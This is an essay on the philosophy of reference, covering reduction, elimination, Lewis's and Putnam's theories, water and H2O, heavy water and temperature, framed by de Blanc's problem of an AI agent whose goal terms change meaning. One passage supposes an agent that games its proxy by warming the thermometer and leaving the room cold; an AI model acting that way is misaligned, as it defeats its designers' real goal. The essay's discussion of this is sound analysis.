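# What happens to a goal when science changes the meaning of its words: reduction, elimination and the cases between

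## How words get their reference and how science can keep or drop what they name

People state most goals in words, and what a goal requires depends on what its words refer to. Scientific discoveries can affect that reference. Chemists explained water as a compound of hydrogen and oxygen and went on believing in water, which philosophers of science call a reduction. Chemists also once believed in phlogiston, a substance they thought burning things gave off, but none believe in it today. Philosophers call this an elimination. They have argued for decades about what separates reduction from elimination, and about words such as "gene" and "disease", whose histories fit neither pattern well. The argument is mostly about scientific theories, but it also matters to anyone whose goal is stated in a word that science might revise.

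Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* discusses an agent whose goal is to keep a region of space, such as a room, at a set temperature. The agent starts with classical physics, and its designer has defined "temperature" by the movement of atoms. Then the agent adopts quantum physics. This changes its world model, which is its representation of what exists and how it behaves (AI writers also call it the agent's ontology). The agent's goal is written as a utility function, a rule that gives each possible state of the world a number for how much the agent wants it. A designer who writes this function by hand assigns numbers to the states in the model, so here the function covers arrangements of classical atoms. In a quantum model atoms are not clearly defined objects, and the model may not include them at all. The function then has no number for any state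 the agent now believes possible, so the agent cannot plan without some translation from the old model to the new, even though the room's temperature has not changed.

Most people would say that the machine should keep heating, because they think "temperature" always named something that the old physics described imperfectly. "Temperature" is a goal term here, meaning that it appears in the statement of a goal and the goal's content depends on what it refers to. Whether most people are right depends on how such words get their reference, and philosophers have two main accounts of this.

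### Reference by description

On a descriptive theory of reference, a term names whatever fits, or fits well enough, the description its users associate with it. "Temperature" names whatever quantity behaves as people think temperature behaves. The philosopher David Lewis made this idea more precise for scientific terms in *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970) and *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (1972). The second paper illustrates it with a story about a murder in a country house.

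Suppose a detective tells a group of people that X, Y and Z conspired to kill Mr. Body, and describes what each of them did. The listeners have never heard these names before and know them only from his story. If the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, in that order, and of no other three people, then X is Plum. This follows from how the detective used the names, so the listeners don't have to adopt it as a further assumption for the sake of tidiness.

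Scientific theories, for Lewis, introduce their terms in the same way. Write the whole theory as one long sentence T[t₁ … tₙ], where the t's are the new terms and everything else is vocabulary that people already understood. Put variables in place of the new terms and the result is a formula, T[x₁ … xₙ]. Any set of things that satisfies the formula, taken in order, is a realization of the theory. The claim that there is at least one realization, ∃x T[x], is the theory's Ramsey sentence, after the philosopher F. P. Ramsey. Lewis's definition then reads

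t = the x such that T[x],

with "the" taken seriously. If exactly one set of things realizes the theory, its terms name those things. If nothing does, they name nothing, which is how Lewis treats "phlogiston". And if two or more sets realize it equally well, they again name nothing, because a role with two occupants has no such thing as *the* occupant. On this last point Lewis departs from Rudolf Carnap, on whose proposal the terms of such a theory would name the parts of some realization or other. Lewis thought the choice arbitrary, and he proposed a test: find out whether people who discovered a second realization would call the theory false.

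A term can have meaning even if it names nothing. Anyone can understand the phrase "the moon of Venus", though Venus has no moon, because anyone can say what the phrase would name if Venus had one. Similarly, a machine's instruction would still be intelligible if the goal term in it turned out to name nothing.

Taken strictly, the definition would leave most scientific terms naming nothing, because scientists nearly always get something wrong. Lewis illustrates the problem by supposing that the detective has made one slip, and Y went up to the attic at 11:37, not 11:17. The detective's story is then true of nobody, yet it would be silly to conclude that X, Y and Z do not exist. Lewis concludes that the terms should name the parts of the nearest realization, provided that there is only one nearest and that it is near enough. In a later paper, *Naming the Colours*, he put "or near enough" into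 the existence claim, with entropy as the example. He did not say how near is near enough, and called the notion hard to analyse but easy to understand.

A simplified theory of temperature might make four claims: temperature makes the mercury climb in a thermometer, two bodies left in contact come to share the same temperature, heat passes from the body with the higher temperature to the body with the lower, and temperature consists in the motion of atoms that have a definite position and speed at every moment. Quantum physics contradicts the fourth claim. If something must satisfy all four to count as temperature, nothing has ever had a temperature, and the engineer's instruction is empty. If any three are enough, the room has a temperature and the machine should carry out the instruction. Lewis uses the laxer standard for everyday talk about the mind. He treats the common platitudes about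 pain, belief and other mental states as a theory, and requires only that most of them be true.

Some claims may matter more than others, so counting how many are true is not enough. Lewis considers, without endorsing it, the supposition that one platitude about the mind is so important that nothing which violates it comes even near to realizing the theory. The platitude might be, for example, that nobody ever believes himself to be in pain without being in pain. If the claim about definite positions and speeds were that important, the room would have no temperature, even with the other three claims true. In *Theory-Dependent Terms*, Papineau (1996) says the main puzzle about such definitions is that nothing seems to decide which of a theory's assumptions belong to the definition of its terms.

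Hilary Putnam tried to settle such cases with a principle of charity. Sabrina Hao recounts his example in *Refining the Causal Descriptivist Theory for Scientific Terms*. Niels Bohr's early description of the electron was false, but Bohr would have accepted reasonable corrections to it, and later did, so Putnam counts the early Bohr as having talked about electrons. He would not apply the principle to believers in phlogiston, because the corrections they needed were not reasonable. Hao objects that Putnam gives no criterion for telling reasonable corrections from unreasonable ones. The objection seems right, and it also applies to Lewis's "near enough". The vagueness does little harm in a history of science, but when a machine's goal depends on the term, whoever sets the standard also decides whether the machine still has anything to pursue.

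When physicists amend a theory, its terms could take their meaning from the amended version or from the original, and Lewis finds a problem with each option. If the current version defines the terms, their meanings shift unnoticed with every small correction, and two scientists who disagree about the exact value of a constant mean different things by the same word. If the original version defines them, a historian of physics knows better than a working physicist what "electron" means. Lewis hoped that the truth lay somewhere in between, but admitted that he did not know what a middle position would look like. The same problem applies to goals. An instruction to keep the room at 20 degrees either changes slightly in meaning with each revision of thermodynamics, or keeps a meaning that the people who now maintain the machine might have to look up.

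Critics most often fault descriptive theories for losing reference too easily. The more theory a description contains, the more certain it is that nothing will fit the description under the next theory. In *Thomas Kuhn and the Causal Theory of Reference*, McDowell sets out the extreme version, in which each term's meaning depends on the entire theory around it. Any change of theory then changes every meaning, and rival scientists are not talking about the same things. Many readers have attributed this view to Kuhn, the historian of science, but McDowell argues that they are wrong. Cummiskey (1992), in *Reference Failure and Scientific Realism*, opens with the consequence Putnam draws, that if no term of older science referred, we should expect that none of today's terms refers either.

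### Reference by sample

In the 1970s, Putnam and Saul Kripke proposed that for many words, the description matters much less in determining what the word refers to. On the causal theory of reference, a term names the kind that the samples used to introduce it belong to, whatever its users believe about that kind. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical causal theories* gives a version in which the term covers everything with the same sort of internal structure as the samples. Philosophers also use the phrase "ostensive anchoring" for fixing what a term names by pointing to samples or instances.

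Hao illustrates the procedure with gold. Someone holds up a piece of it and says, in effect, "let's call this sort of yellow metal gold", and the word then names that sort of stuff. If gold later turned out to be green, the speaker would have been wrong about the colour but would still have been talking about gold, because the description only helped to direct attention. People who were not present learn the word from those who were and pass it on, and they don't need accurate beliefs about gold for the word to keep its reference. Similarly, people who mention Einstein refer to him even though most of them could say little about him that is both true and specific.

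The stuff itself, then, fixes what a word refers to, whatever anyone thinks about it. Putnam argued for this with an imaginary planet, Twin Earth, whose lakes hold something that looks like water but is not. The same idea helps with the heated room. Suppose that the engineer, instead of defining temperature in terms of atoms, had pointed at an ice bath, a kettle and a warm wall, and told the machine that temperature is the quantity in which they differ and which the thermometer tracks. If physics then changed, the instruction would still refer to the same quantity. The machine would have learned something new about that quantity, and the heater would stay on.

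However, the rule depends on the phrase "of the same kind", and a sample belongs to many kinds. A wedding ring is a sample of gold, but also of metal and of jewellery, and pointing at it does not settle which the speaker means. *Externalism without Essentialism* argues that Putnam himself made natural kinds relative to interests, and that the standard for "same substance" therefore varies from theory to theory. If so, the causal theory cannot guarantee that a word keeps referring to the same thing when beliefs change. This difficulty about sameness is much like the one that troubled Lewis about nearness, but it is less severe, because the samples themselves do not change when chemical theory does.

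The best-known weakness of the causal theory is that it preserves reference too easily. Speakers can't point to a sample of something unobservable, so they have to introduce its name as a word for whatever causes certain effects. Almost every effect has some cause, so almost every word introduced this way refers to something. If "phlogiston" named whatever is responsible for combustion, then it named oxygen, and phlogiston existed after all. Hao and several earlier writers want a compromise, causal descriptivism, which also requires the cause to work roughly as the theory describes.

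### What can happen to a word

Reduction means explaining one theory or kind by a more basic one while still holding that the explained thing exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Reduction* gives an example: if thoughts reduce to brain states, and brain states are real, then thoughts are real too. Some philosophers also count replacement as reduction, but most use the word only when the explained thing is still held to exist. In the standard model, due to Ernest Nagel, scientists derive the laws of the old theory from the new one using bridge laws, which link the terms of the two theories.

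Lewis disagreed with the many philosophers who have thought of bridge laws as extra assumptions, adopted because they simplify the total picture. In one of his examples, biologists explain some process by positing a hormone, a chemical of unknown composition that certain cells secrete and that speeds up certain reactions. Years later biochemists find that one substance, with a known formula, does precisely this and that nothing else does. It follows from the definition of the term that this substance is the hormone, so no extra assumption is needed. More often, though, as Lewis himself says, scientists reduce a corrected version of a theory and reject the original as false. We then have to ask again how closely something must fit the original theory to count as what its terms name.

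Such correction is revision, in which people change their claims about a thing but still hold that it exists. Revision accompanies most reductions and can be small or very large. In elimination, people replace a theory and conclude that its term refers to nothing.

Sometimes an old term splits because it turns out to cover several distinct things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* reports the philosopher Paul Griffiths's argument that the word "emotion" groups together three kinds of state: quick automatic responses such as fear, more thoughtful ones such as jealousy or shame, and states that are largely social constructions. Different mechanisms almost certainly underlie them, and he would have psychologists drop the general category. He does not deny that people get frightened or ashamed. The same entry compares emotions to weeds, which are real plants,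 though no botanist would use "weed" as a scientific category. Under Lewis's rule, if the three kinds come equally near to what people believe about emotion, the word names nothing, which is a strange result for a word with so many real instances. An ordinary speaker would be more likely to say that there are three sorts of emotion.

In 1974 Steven Savitt sorted these outcomes by whether the things the old theory dealt with still exist according to the new one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his distinction grew out of a confusion among philosophers who wanted to replace talk of the mind with talk of the brain. Some of them claimed both that sensations are brain processes and that there are no sensations, only brain processes. William Lycan and George Pappas pointed out in 1972 that these claims are incompatible, and Savitt's terms helped to keep them apart. In ontologically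 conservative theory change, which includes reduction, the things in the old theory find a place in the new one, often after a good deal of revision. For example, physicists came to identify light with a form of electromagnetic radiation without ever denying that light exists. In ontologically radical theory change, which includes elimination, the new theory has no place for them. Physicians once explained some strange behaviour by demons, but nothing in a modern account of schizophrenia or Tourette's syndrome resembles a malevolent spirit closely enough to count as one. Splitting fits this scheme badly, because the instances survive but the category may not.

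### Prediction and pursuit

For someone who only wants to predict, it matters little whether science keeps or drops what a word names. A physician who stops believing in demons gives up a word and predicts her patients' behaviour better than before. On Lewis's account, even a true theory's new names are unnecessary for prediction. The theory's Ramsey sentence, which has variables in place of those names, implies exactly the same statements in the old vocabulary as the full theory, including every forecast about the mercury in the thermometer.

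A goal can stop guiding action if a word in it names nothing. Suppose that the strict reading of "temperature" is correct and the word names nothing. In the logic that Lewis borrowed from Dana Scott, we can stipulate that a simple sentence containing an empty name is always false. "The temperature of the room is 20 degrees" is then false whether the heater is on or off. A utility function that rewards only the truth of that sentence gives every state of the world the same score, so a machine using it has no reason to choose one action over another. Goals of avoidance have the opposite problem, because they are always met. A machine with the task of keeping phlogiston out of a room has already succeeded, even if the room is on fire.

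De Blanc considers avoiding the problem by stating the goal in terms of what the agent senses, since a change of physics leaves a thermometer's readings alone, but finds this unsatisfactory. The designer cares about the state of the room, and the reading is only a proxy for it. An agent that cares about the reading may try to manipulate it, for instance by warming the thermometer and leaving the room cold.

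People seem to manage better when a word in one of their goals turns out to name nothing, because they can fall back on the wish behind the goal. A family that hired an exorcist to drive the demons out of their son had a goal of this kind. If they learned that there were no demons, they would still want the boy to stop suffering, as they had all along, and a neurologist might help with that. An agent can fall back on such a wish only if its goals include it. If its designer had specified only that the demons be driven out, the agent would have no other goal to guide it.

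## Water and H2O

"Water" is the standard example of a folk term (a word in ordinary use before any scientific theory of what it names) that kept its referent through a scientific revolution. Educated people thought water was an element until the 1780s, and chemists then argued about its composition into the 1860s, but none of them concluded that water did not exist. If a town council had resolved in 1750 to keep its reservoir full of water, its successors could have carried out the resolution throughout the dispute without changing what they did.

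### How chemists arrived at the formula

In *Water*, Hasok Chang (2012) presents the history as a series of choices that could reasonably have gone the other way. Henry Cavendish made water by exploding two gases together, and Antoine Lavoisier concluded that water was a compound of those gases, hydrogen and oxygen. Cavendish and Joseph Priestley explained the experiment differently, keeping water as an element, and Chang thinks the evidence of the time did not settle the matter. After 1800, chemists could use the newly invented battery to turn water into hydrogen and oxygen and nothing else, which looked like proof that Lavoisier was right. But the two gases came off at electrodes some distance apart, which was odd if each particle of water was breaking in two. Johann Ritter proposed that electricity was combining with water to make each gas, so that water was an element. Nobody explained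 the separation convincingly until Svante Arrhenius, almost a century later.

John Dalton's atomic theory, published in 1808, raised the further question of how many atoms of each element a particle of water contains. Experiments showed that oxygen and hydrogen combine in a ratio of about 8 to 1 by weight. If a particle of water has one atom of each, an oxygen atom must weigh about 8 times as much as a hydrogen atom. If it has two atoms of hydrogen and one of oxygen, the figure is about 16. Chemists needed either the formula or the atomic weights to work out the other, and they knew neither. Dalton admitted he could not be certain and assumed the simplest combination, HO.

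Amedeo Avogadro reasoned that since two volumes of hydrogen combine with one of oxygen, water should be H2O if equal volumes of gas contain equal numbers of particles. But the reaction gives two volumes of water vapour, and by this reasoning it should give one. To explain this, he proposed that the particles of hydrogen and oxygen gas are pairs of atoms, which separate in the reaction. Most chemists found this arbitrary. Many believed that atoms hold together because they have opposite electric charges, and two atoms of the same element would have the same charge. For decades chemists wrote HO, H2O or H4O2, depending on which system of atomic weights they used. They agreed on H2O only after organic chemists had developed a theory of molecular structure based on valency, the number of bonds an atom can form, as Chang explains in *HO or H2O?*.

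Throughout, the chemists agreed about which liquid they were analysing, and they could collect it from a river or a pump without knowing its formula. It also mattered that the samples turned out to have the same underlying composition. *Methodological Encounters with the Phenomenal Kind* gives the example that someone who sees sugar dissolve in one clear, odourless, drinkable liquid can expect it to dissolve in the next, because both are H2O. If rivers and wells had turned out to hold several unrelated liquids, "water" might have been split into several terms, as Griffiths thinks "emotion" should be.

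### Twin Earth

Putnam's Twin Earth is like our planet except that the liquid in its lakes and taps, which looks and tastes like water and quenches thirst, has a different chemical composition, which he abbreviates as XYZ. Before either planet had any chemistry, a woman on Earth and her duplicate on Twin Earth would have had the same beliefs about the liquid they drank and described it in the same words. Yet Putnam says that "water" referred to H2O when the first woman used it and to XYZ when the second did. If he is right, something outside their heads must make the difference, and the obvious candidate is the liquid each of them had been dealing with. According to *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms* (2021), arguments like this one led many philosophers to give up description theories for such words in favour of causal ones.

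Putnam's argument depends on the judgement that XYZ is not water. A descriptivist can reject this and say the word covers both liquids, as "jewellery" covers both gold rings and silver ones. Other descriptivists accept it and include the local samples in the description, so that "water" means something like "whatever stuff actually fills the lakes around here". The argument is therefore strongest against a description that lists only how water looks, tastes and behaves.

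Kripke drew a stronger conclusion, that water could not have been anything but H2O. According to him, when we try to imagine chemists analysing water and finding XYZ, we are imagining a world without water, where some other liquid fills the lakes. "Water" names a certain substance, and it still refers to that substance when we describe how things might have been. If being that substance consists in having that composition, then nothing with another composition could be water. *Knowledge of Manifest Natural Kinds* (2023) states the claim as "For all x, x is water iff x is H2O" and classes it as a necessary truth that people can know only a posteriori, that is, through experience. Before Kripke, many philosophers had assumed that necessary truths were the ones people could know by reflection alone.

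The weak point is the condition that composition determines whether something is the same substance. Kripke took this to be part of the nature of substances. *Externalism without Essentialism* separates Putnam from Kripke on this point and argues that without such a view of essences, Putnam has no adequate support for his verdict about Twin Earth. This seems fair. If what counts as the same substance depends on the speaker's interests, a thirsty traveller on Twin Earth has as much right to call XYZ water as a chemist has to deny it.

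### What a body of water contains

Even on Earth, we have to be careful in saying that water is H2O. Hendry (2006), in *Elements, Compounds, and Other Chemical Kinds*, explains that in pure liquid water a small proportion of the molecules are always breaking up to form H3O⁺ and OH⁻ ions, which later recombine. Other molecules link into ice-like clusters that constantly form and fall apart. A glass of water is therefore a changing mixture, and only some of what it contains is single H2O molecules.

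It is hard to dismiss the ions and clusters as impurities. Water conducts electricity because of its ions, so if they were impurities, the measured conductivity of water would really belong to a solution of something else in water. The clusters resemble ice, and chemists count ice as water when they ask how much water there is on Mars. Paul Needham and Jaap van Brakel conclude that water is a macroscopic substance, which chemists identify by properties such as its melting and boiling points. Its microscopic structure may explain those properties, but they argue that it doesn't follow that this structure is what makes it water.

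Hendry accepts the chemistry and tries to keep the slogan. He proposes that water is the substance that forms when H2O molecules come together and interact freely. Some of the molecules get used up, as eggs do in a cake, so they are ingredients of water and need not all survive in it. He admits that the proposal may be too broad, because it sets no minimum on how many molecules must survive. But it explains why making water requires making or gathering H2O molecules, which is hard to explain if structure is irrelevant. Kripke's claim then survives only as a statement about what water forms from, not as the simple identity that the slogan suggests.

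Michael Weisberg raises a different doubt in *Water is not H2O*. He points out that philosophers of language have assumed that the kind ordinary speakers mean by "water" matches a kind that chemists recognise. They need this assumption because otherwise chemists could not discover what the ordinary word covers. The assumption is harmless for ions and clusters, since every reservoir has always contained them and no one has ever wanted to take them out. It matters more when chemists discover something that ordinary speakers have never encountered.

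### Heavy water and the qua problem

In the early 1930s scientists discovered deuterium, a form of hydrogen whose atoms have a neutron as well as a proton and weigh about twice as much as ordinary hydrogen atoms. Deuterium and oxygen form heavy water, D2O, a clear liquid about 10 per cent denser than ordinary water, with slightly higher freezing and boiling points. Heavy water is not radioactive, but according to *Stable isotopes*, people sometimes think it is because the nuclear industry uses it in reactors. Only about 0.015 per cent of natural hydrogen is deuterium, and *Divergent Molecular Responses to Heavy Water in Arabidopsis thaliana* puts the chance that a given water molecule has two deuterium atoms at about 1 in 44 million.

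Heavy water is harmless in small amounts but harmful in large ones. *The biological impact of deuterium and therapeutic potential of deuterium-depleted water* reviews the animal experiments. Female mice whose drinking water was 25 per cent D2O had fewer successful pregnancies and lost more of their young. In rats, survival fell when heavy water replaced about 30 per cent of the water in the body, and mice could not survive for long once the share passed 35 per cent.

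Joseph LaPorte argues that there was no fact of the matter about whether the word "water", as people used it before heavy water was discovered, covered heavy water. In a thought experiment that Hendry recounts, scientists who have never heard of isotopes (atoms of one element that differ in weight) travel to a planet whose rivers and lakes are full of heavy water (D2O). They put fish from Earth into a lake, the fish soon die, and the scientists conclude that the liquid is not water. Their colleagues at home discover deuterium, decide that it is a kind of hydrogen, and class heavy water as water. LaPorte thinks that neither group has made a mistake, because earlier usage had left the question open and each group settled it by a decision.

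Chemists disagreed about how to classify isotopes. In 1923 their international union defined an element by its nuclear charge, the number of protons, so atoms of the same element could differ in weight. In the 1930s Ida Noddack objected that ordinary hydrogen and deuterium cannot be chemically the same, since electrolysis separates them. She proposed a system of about 260 elements, one for each isotope.

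Hendry replies to LaPorte that the earlier usage was more definite than it looks. When Lavoisier prepared hydrogen, his methods collected any atoms with one proton, whatever their weight. Lavoisier also meant the names of elements to pick out whatever survives in compounds and explains their behaviour, which depends overwhelmingly on nuclear charge. In chlorine, for example, the heavier isotope slows reactions by a factor of only about 1.01. Hydrogen is an extreme case because an extra neutron makes a large difference to such a light atom, and heavy water can slow some processes in living things by a factor of 6 or 7. Hendry argues that if deuterium was always hydrogen, then heavy water was always water, provided the same interests govern the names of compounds.

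This is a good reply for "water" as chemists use the word. But Hendry himself notes that people used "water" and "gold" independently of chemistry, and that his argument depends on the interests of chemists. A town council cares about drinking, washing and putting out fires, and has no special reason to care about nuclear charge. LaPorte's view seems more plausible for the word as the council uses it.

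The same general difficulty arose with the wedding ring, which a speaker can point to as gold, as metal or as jewellery. Philosophers call it the qua problem, from the Latin for "as". The water in a jug from the town's reservoir is a sample of H2O, but also of compounds of hydrogen and oxygen, of liquids that people can live on, and of water that is almost free of D2O. The first council members could not have picked out one of these kinds just by pointing at the jug.

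Michael Devitt and Kim Sterelny, two defenders of the causal theory, concede that whoever introduces a name must have some general category in mind, such as "animal" or "material object". Raatikainen (2007), in *Theories of Reference and the Philosophy of Science*, regards the concession as small, since people who pick up the word later need not know the category. The category does rule out some mistakes, since someone who means a liquid by "water" is not naming the jug. But ordinary water and heavy water are both liquids and both substances, so an eighteenth-century speaker probably had no category in mind that would separate them. To do so, the speaker would have needed a view about isotopes, or at least about whether "water" should apply to something very like water that turned out to kill fish.

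The descriptive theory does no better. Heavy water fits most of what people believe about water, but not the important belief that we can live on it. Lewis left open whether it fits the description closely enough to count as water.

### What people call water

Philosophers have mostly relied on their own sense of what counts as water, but psychologists have tested other people's. Barbara Malt's *Water is Not H2O* (1994) reported four experiments, with 159 undergraduates, on whether people call a liquid "water" because they believe it consists of H2O. A strong form of psychological essentialism, the theory that people think of kinds as having a hidden nature that makes them what they are, predicts that they do. In one experiment participants estimated the percentage of H2O in liquids that are called water and liquids that are not. Their average estimates were 91 per cent for tea and 83 per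 cent for salt water. The estimates were poor predictors of which liquids people call water. A liquid's use, location and source also seemed to matter, although judgements about sentences suggested that "water" may have a stricter sense that depends on H2O.

Barbara Abbott replied that tea is water, and that we call it tea only because the more specific name is more informative. This may be right about what tea is, but it is little help to someone who has set a goal. A council that asked for a reservoir full of water and got one full of tea would think the engineer had misunderstood. If the engineer had gone only by the H2O content that Malt's participants estimated, he would have had to prefer tea to salt water.

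*Water Is and Is Not H2O, Depending on Who You Ask* (Mazzuca, Arcovito and colleagues, 2025) is an Italian study that repeated much of Malt's work and added chemists, who might use the word "water" more strictly because they work with chemical composition. Groups of 22 or 23 people estimated the percentage of H2O in 47 liquids, which were either all waters or all non-waters. The laypeople's average estimates for each liquid ran from about 46 to 82 per cent for the waters and from 26 to 82 per cent for the non-waters, so the two sets overlapped almost entirely. The chemists' estimates were higher and more accurate, running from 85 to over 99 per cent for the waters, but their estimates for some non-waters reached 96 per cent. No cut-off on H2O content would have sorted the liquids correctly for either group.

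Other participants rated how typical each water was and how central it was to human life. The two ratings were strongly correlated (0.87 for laypeople and 0.80 for chemists), while typicality had no significant correlation with estimated H2O content in either group. The estimates slightly improved predictions of the chemists' typicality ratings, and in a later task with sentences, chemical composition affected what the chemists accepted as water. The groups were small, but the main pattern matches the one Malt found thirty years earlier in another language.

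In *Water is and is not H2O*, Tobia, Newman and Knobe tested Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment. They recruited 600 people online and analysed the answers of the 391 who passed two comprehension checks. Each participant read about something that lacked the inner structure of water, gold or a tiger. In some versions it resembled the real thing on the surface, and in others it did not. Participants then chose one of three statements about it. For the liquid that resembled water, 25 per cent chose Putnam's answer, that it is not water, and 21 per cent said that it is. The other 54 per cent chose the statement that there is a sense in which the liquid is water but also a sense in which it is ultimately not truly water at all. When the liquid did not resemble water, 81 per cent said that it was not water.

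The longer statement might have appealed to people who were merely unsure or who saw the liquid as a borderline case. In a second experiment, 182 people therefore rated their agreement with each half of the statement separately, from 1 to 7. For substances with the right appearance, the average rating was 4.73 for the claim that the substance in a sense belongs to the kind, and 4.39 for the claim that in a sense it does not. Both averages are a little above the midpoint of 4. Tobia and colleagues think the results favour the view that people have two separate standards for "water", one for surface properties and one for deeper structure, but they do not claim to have shown it.

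Later evidence is mixed. *Are Natural Kind Terms Ambiguous?* (2023) reports an experiment with 600 participants and three ways of asking the question. The results did not confirm that such words have two senses, and were consistent with inner structure being the only standard for applying them. *Reports from Twin Earth* (2019) describes three experiments in which people used both appearance and structure. It calls their judgements "gradual", varying with how similar a new sample was to familiar ones. It therefore remains uncertain whether "water" has two senses or one flexible one.

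For goals, the more useful finding of Tobia and colleagues is that the setting affects whether people count something as a member of a kind. They told 456 people about a dispute over whether something from Twin Earth counted as water, gold or a tiger. In one version, a university had to give students the real thing for a practical science test. In another, a town required approval for certain uses, such as filling a home pool with water. People were more willing to say the Twin Earth version counted under the town's rule than under the university's. The researchers found the same effect with genetically modified salmon, both in an online sample of 150 and among 193 graduate students, mostly at Harvard, Princeton, Stanford and Yale. Carelessness or lack of education is therefore unlikely to explain it.

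### Keeping the reservoir full

The discovery that water is H2O did not affect the council's resolution of 1750, because it did not change which liquids counted as water. After Lavoisier, later members could still accept anything from the river that the original members would have accepted. Deuterium also made no practical difference at first, since the reservoir had always held a trace of it.

Now suppose that someone offers to fill the reservoir with heavy water. The gauge would read full, the liquid would look right, and most chemists would call it a form of water, since it is a compound of two parts hydrogen to one of oxygen. But if the town drinks from the reservoir, people who drank nothing else could eventually fall seriously ill. The council would certainly refuse. It might say that "water" never meant this, but its predecessors had no view about isotopes and had never seen heavy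 water in quantity, so they cannot have meant to exclude it. Heavy water would still not serve their purpose in wanting a full reservoir, even if it counts as water.

The answer changes if the council wants the water for a different reason. If the reservoir only supplies fire hoses, heavy water would work, though it would be extremely expensive. A reactor's operators may want heavy water and have no use for ordinary water. If the reservoir held a mixture, the council would also have to decide how much D2O is too much, and it couldn't get that figure from chemistry or from the meaning of "water". The experiments on mice could help it set a limit, but only once it has said that the water is for drinking.

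## Temperature and molecular motion

Philosophers often use temperature as an example of a successful reduction. According to the textbook version, nineteenth-century physicists discovered that a body's temperature is the average kinetic energy of its molecules, the energy of their motion. Nobody concluded that temperature did not exist. The designer in de Blanc's example similarly defined "temperature" by the movement of atoms. The definition works for the air in a room, but it fails for many other things that have a temperature.

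### Nagel's two conditions

The first condition in Nagel's model of reduction is derivability, which means that scientists can deduce the laws of the old theory from those of the new one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intertheory Relations in Physics* explains that this condition is appealing because true premises can only yield true conclusions, so anyone who accepts the new theory has a reason to go on using the old one.

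Often the old theory contains a word that the new one lacks. Thermodynamics, the theory of heat and work, has laws about temperature, but Newton's mechanics deals only with things like mass, position and force. Nobody can deduce a law about temperature from premises that don't contain the word. Nagel's second condition, connectability, therefore requires a bridge law linking each missing word to the vocabulary of the new theory.

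According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nagel considered whether a bridge law might be a statement of what the words mean, a convention that scientists adopt, or a claim of fact. The last is the most natural reading for temperature, since people used thermometers long before they knew anything about molecules. In 1970 he added that a bridge law may state that two properties are identical, or only that a law of nature connects the things that have them.

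### Deriving the gas law

*Inter-Theory Relations in Physics* (2018) describes the ideal gas law as Nagel's central example. The law is pV = NkT, where p is the pressure of a gas, V its volume, N the number of molecules, T the temperature measured from absolute zero, and k Boltzmann's constant. Experimenters found how pressure, volume and temperature vary together by squeezing and heating gases, without relying on any theory of molecules.

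To derive the law, imagine N molecules of mass m in a cubical box with sides of length L. A molecule that hits a wall head-on at speed vₓ bounces back at the same speed, so its momentum changes by 2mvₓ. It crosses the box and returns in a time of 2L/vₓ, so on average it pushes on the wall with a force of mvₓ²/L. Adding up the forces from all the molecules and dividing by the area of the wall gives p = Nm⟨vₓ²⟩/V, where the angle brackets stand for an average. Since the molecules move equally in all three dimensions, ⟨vₓ²⟩ is a third of ⟨v²⟩. The kinetic energy E of a molecule is ½mv², so

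pV = (2/3)N⟨E⟩.

This is pure mechanics, and temperature has not yet appeared. The bridge law brings it in:

⟨E⟩ = (3/2)kT.

Substituting this into the previous equation gives pV = NkT.

At 300 K (about 27 °C), the average kinetic energy of a gas molecule is 1.5 × (1.38 × 10⁻²³) × 300, or about 6.2 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A nitrogen molecule with that energy travels at roughly 500 metres per second. If a one-litre bottle holds 2.45 × 10²² such molecules, the mechanical equation gives a pressure of about 101,000 pascals, which is ordinary atmospheric pressure.

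*The Reduction of Theories*, Anderson's set of slides on Nagel, gets the bridge law by comparing the two equations for pV. Because this reads the bridge law off the gas law, using it only to recover the gas law would be circular. But the bridge law also implies that light and heavy molecules at the same temperature have the same average energy, so hydrogen molecules should move nearly four times as fast as nitrogen molecules, which experimenters can check. Nagel thought that the bridge laws of any interesting reduction should be hypotheses open to this sort of test.

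### What else has a temperature

Chua (2023), in *T Falls Apart*, describes four ways physicists can determine temperature. They can read it from a thermometer. They can imagine an ideal engine running between a hot body and a cold one, and define the ratio of the two temperatures as the ratio of the heat the engine takes from the hot body to the heat it gives to the cold one. They can use the average energy of molecules. Or they can examine the radiation a body gives off, since an ideal radiator emits energy in proportion to T⁴ and glows at shorter wavelengths as it gets hotter. Chua thinks we believe these methods measure a single quantity because they agree so closely. For instance, an air thermometer kept at constant volume differs from the theoretical ideal by only about 0.6 degrees at 1000 °C.

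Only one of these methods refers to molecules. A hot oven with all the air pumped out would still be filled with radiation, and that radiation would have a temperature even though no molecules were left to move. *Is thermodynamics fundamental?* (te Vrugt, Needham and Schmitz, 2022) criticizes the way the textbook identity has become the model of a successful reduction, even though it is wrong for most systems.

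Equating temperature with average kinetic energy can be wrong even for things made of atoms. In quantum physics, a vibrating atom can gain energy only in steps of a certain size. In a very cold solid there is rarely enough energy for a step, so the average kinetic energy is no longer proportional to the temperature. The atoms also never stop moving completely, and their remaining movement is called zero-point motion. Applying the formula for a gas to a crystal cooled almost to absolute zero would therefore give a temperature well above zero.

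Needham (2010), in *Nagel's analysis of reduction*, points out that even a gas has a temperature only when it has settled into equilibrium, although its molecules always have some average kinetic energy. A gas in the middle of an explosion therefore has no temperature.

Physicists have a more general definition:

1/T = ∂S/∂E.

Here S is entropy, which measures how many microscopic arrangements are compatible with what we can observe of the body as a whole. If there are W equally likely arrangements, S = k ln W. E is now the energy of the whole body, and ∂S/∂E is the rate at which entropy rises as energy is added at fixed volume. The colder a body is, the more a given small amount of added energy increases its entropy. *What Is the Temperature?* (2020) notes that this definition does not depend on the motion of particles.

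The definition explains how temperature behaves. When a joule passes from a hot body to a cold one, the cold body gains more entropy than the hot one loses. More arrangements are therefore available after the transfer than before it, which makes the transfer overwhelmingly likely. The flow stops when ∂S/∂E is the same in both bodies, meaning that they have the same temperature. In an ideal gas, W is proportional to E^(3N/2), so ∂S/∂E is 3Nk/(2E). Setting this equal to 1/T gives an average energy per molecule of (3/2)kT, so the textbook bridge law is a special case of the general definition.

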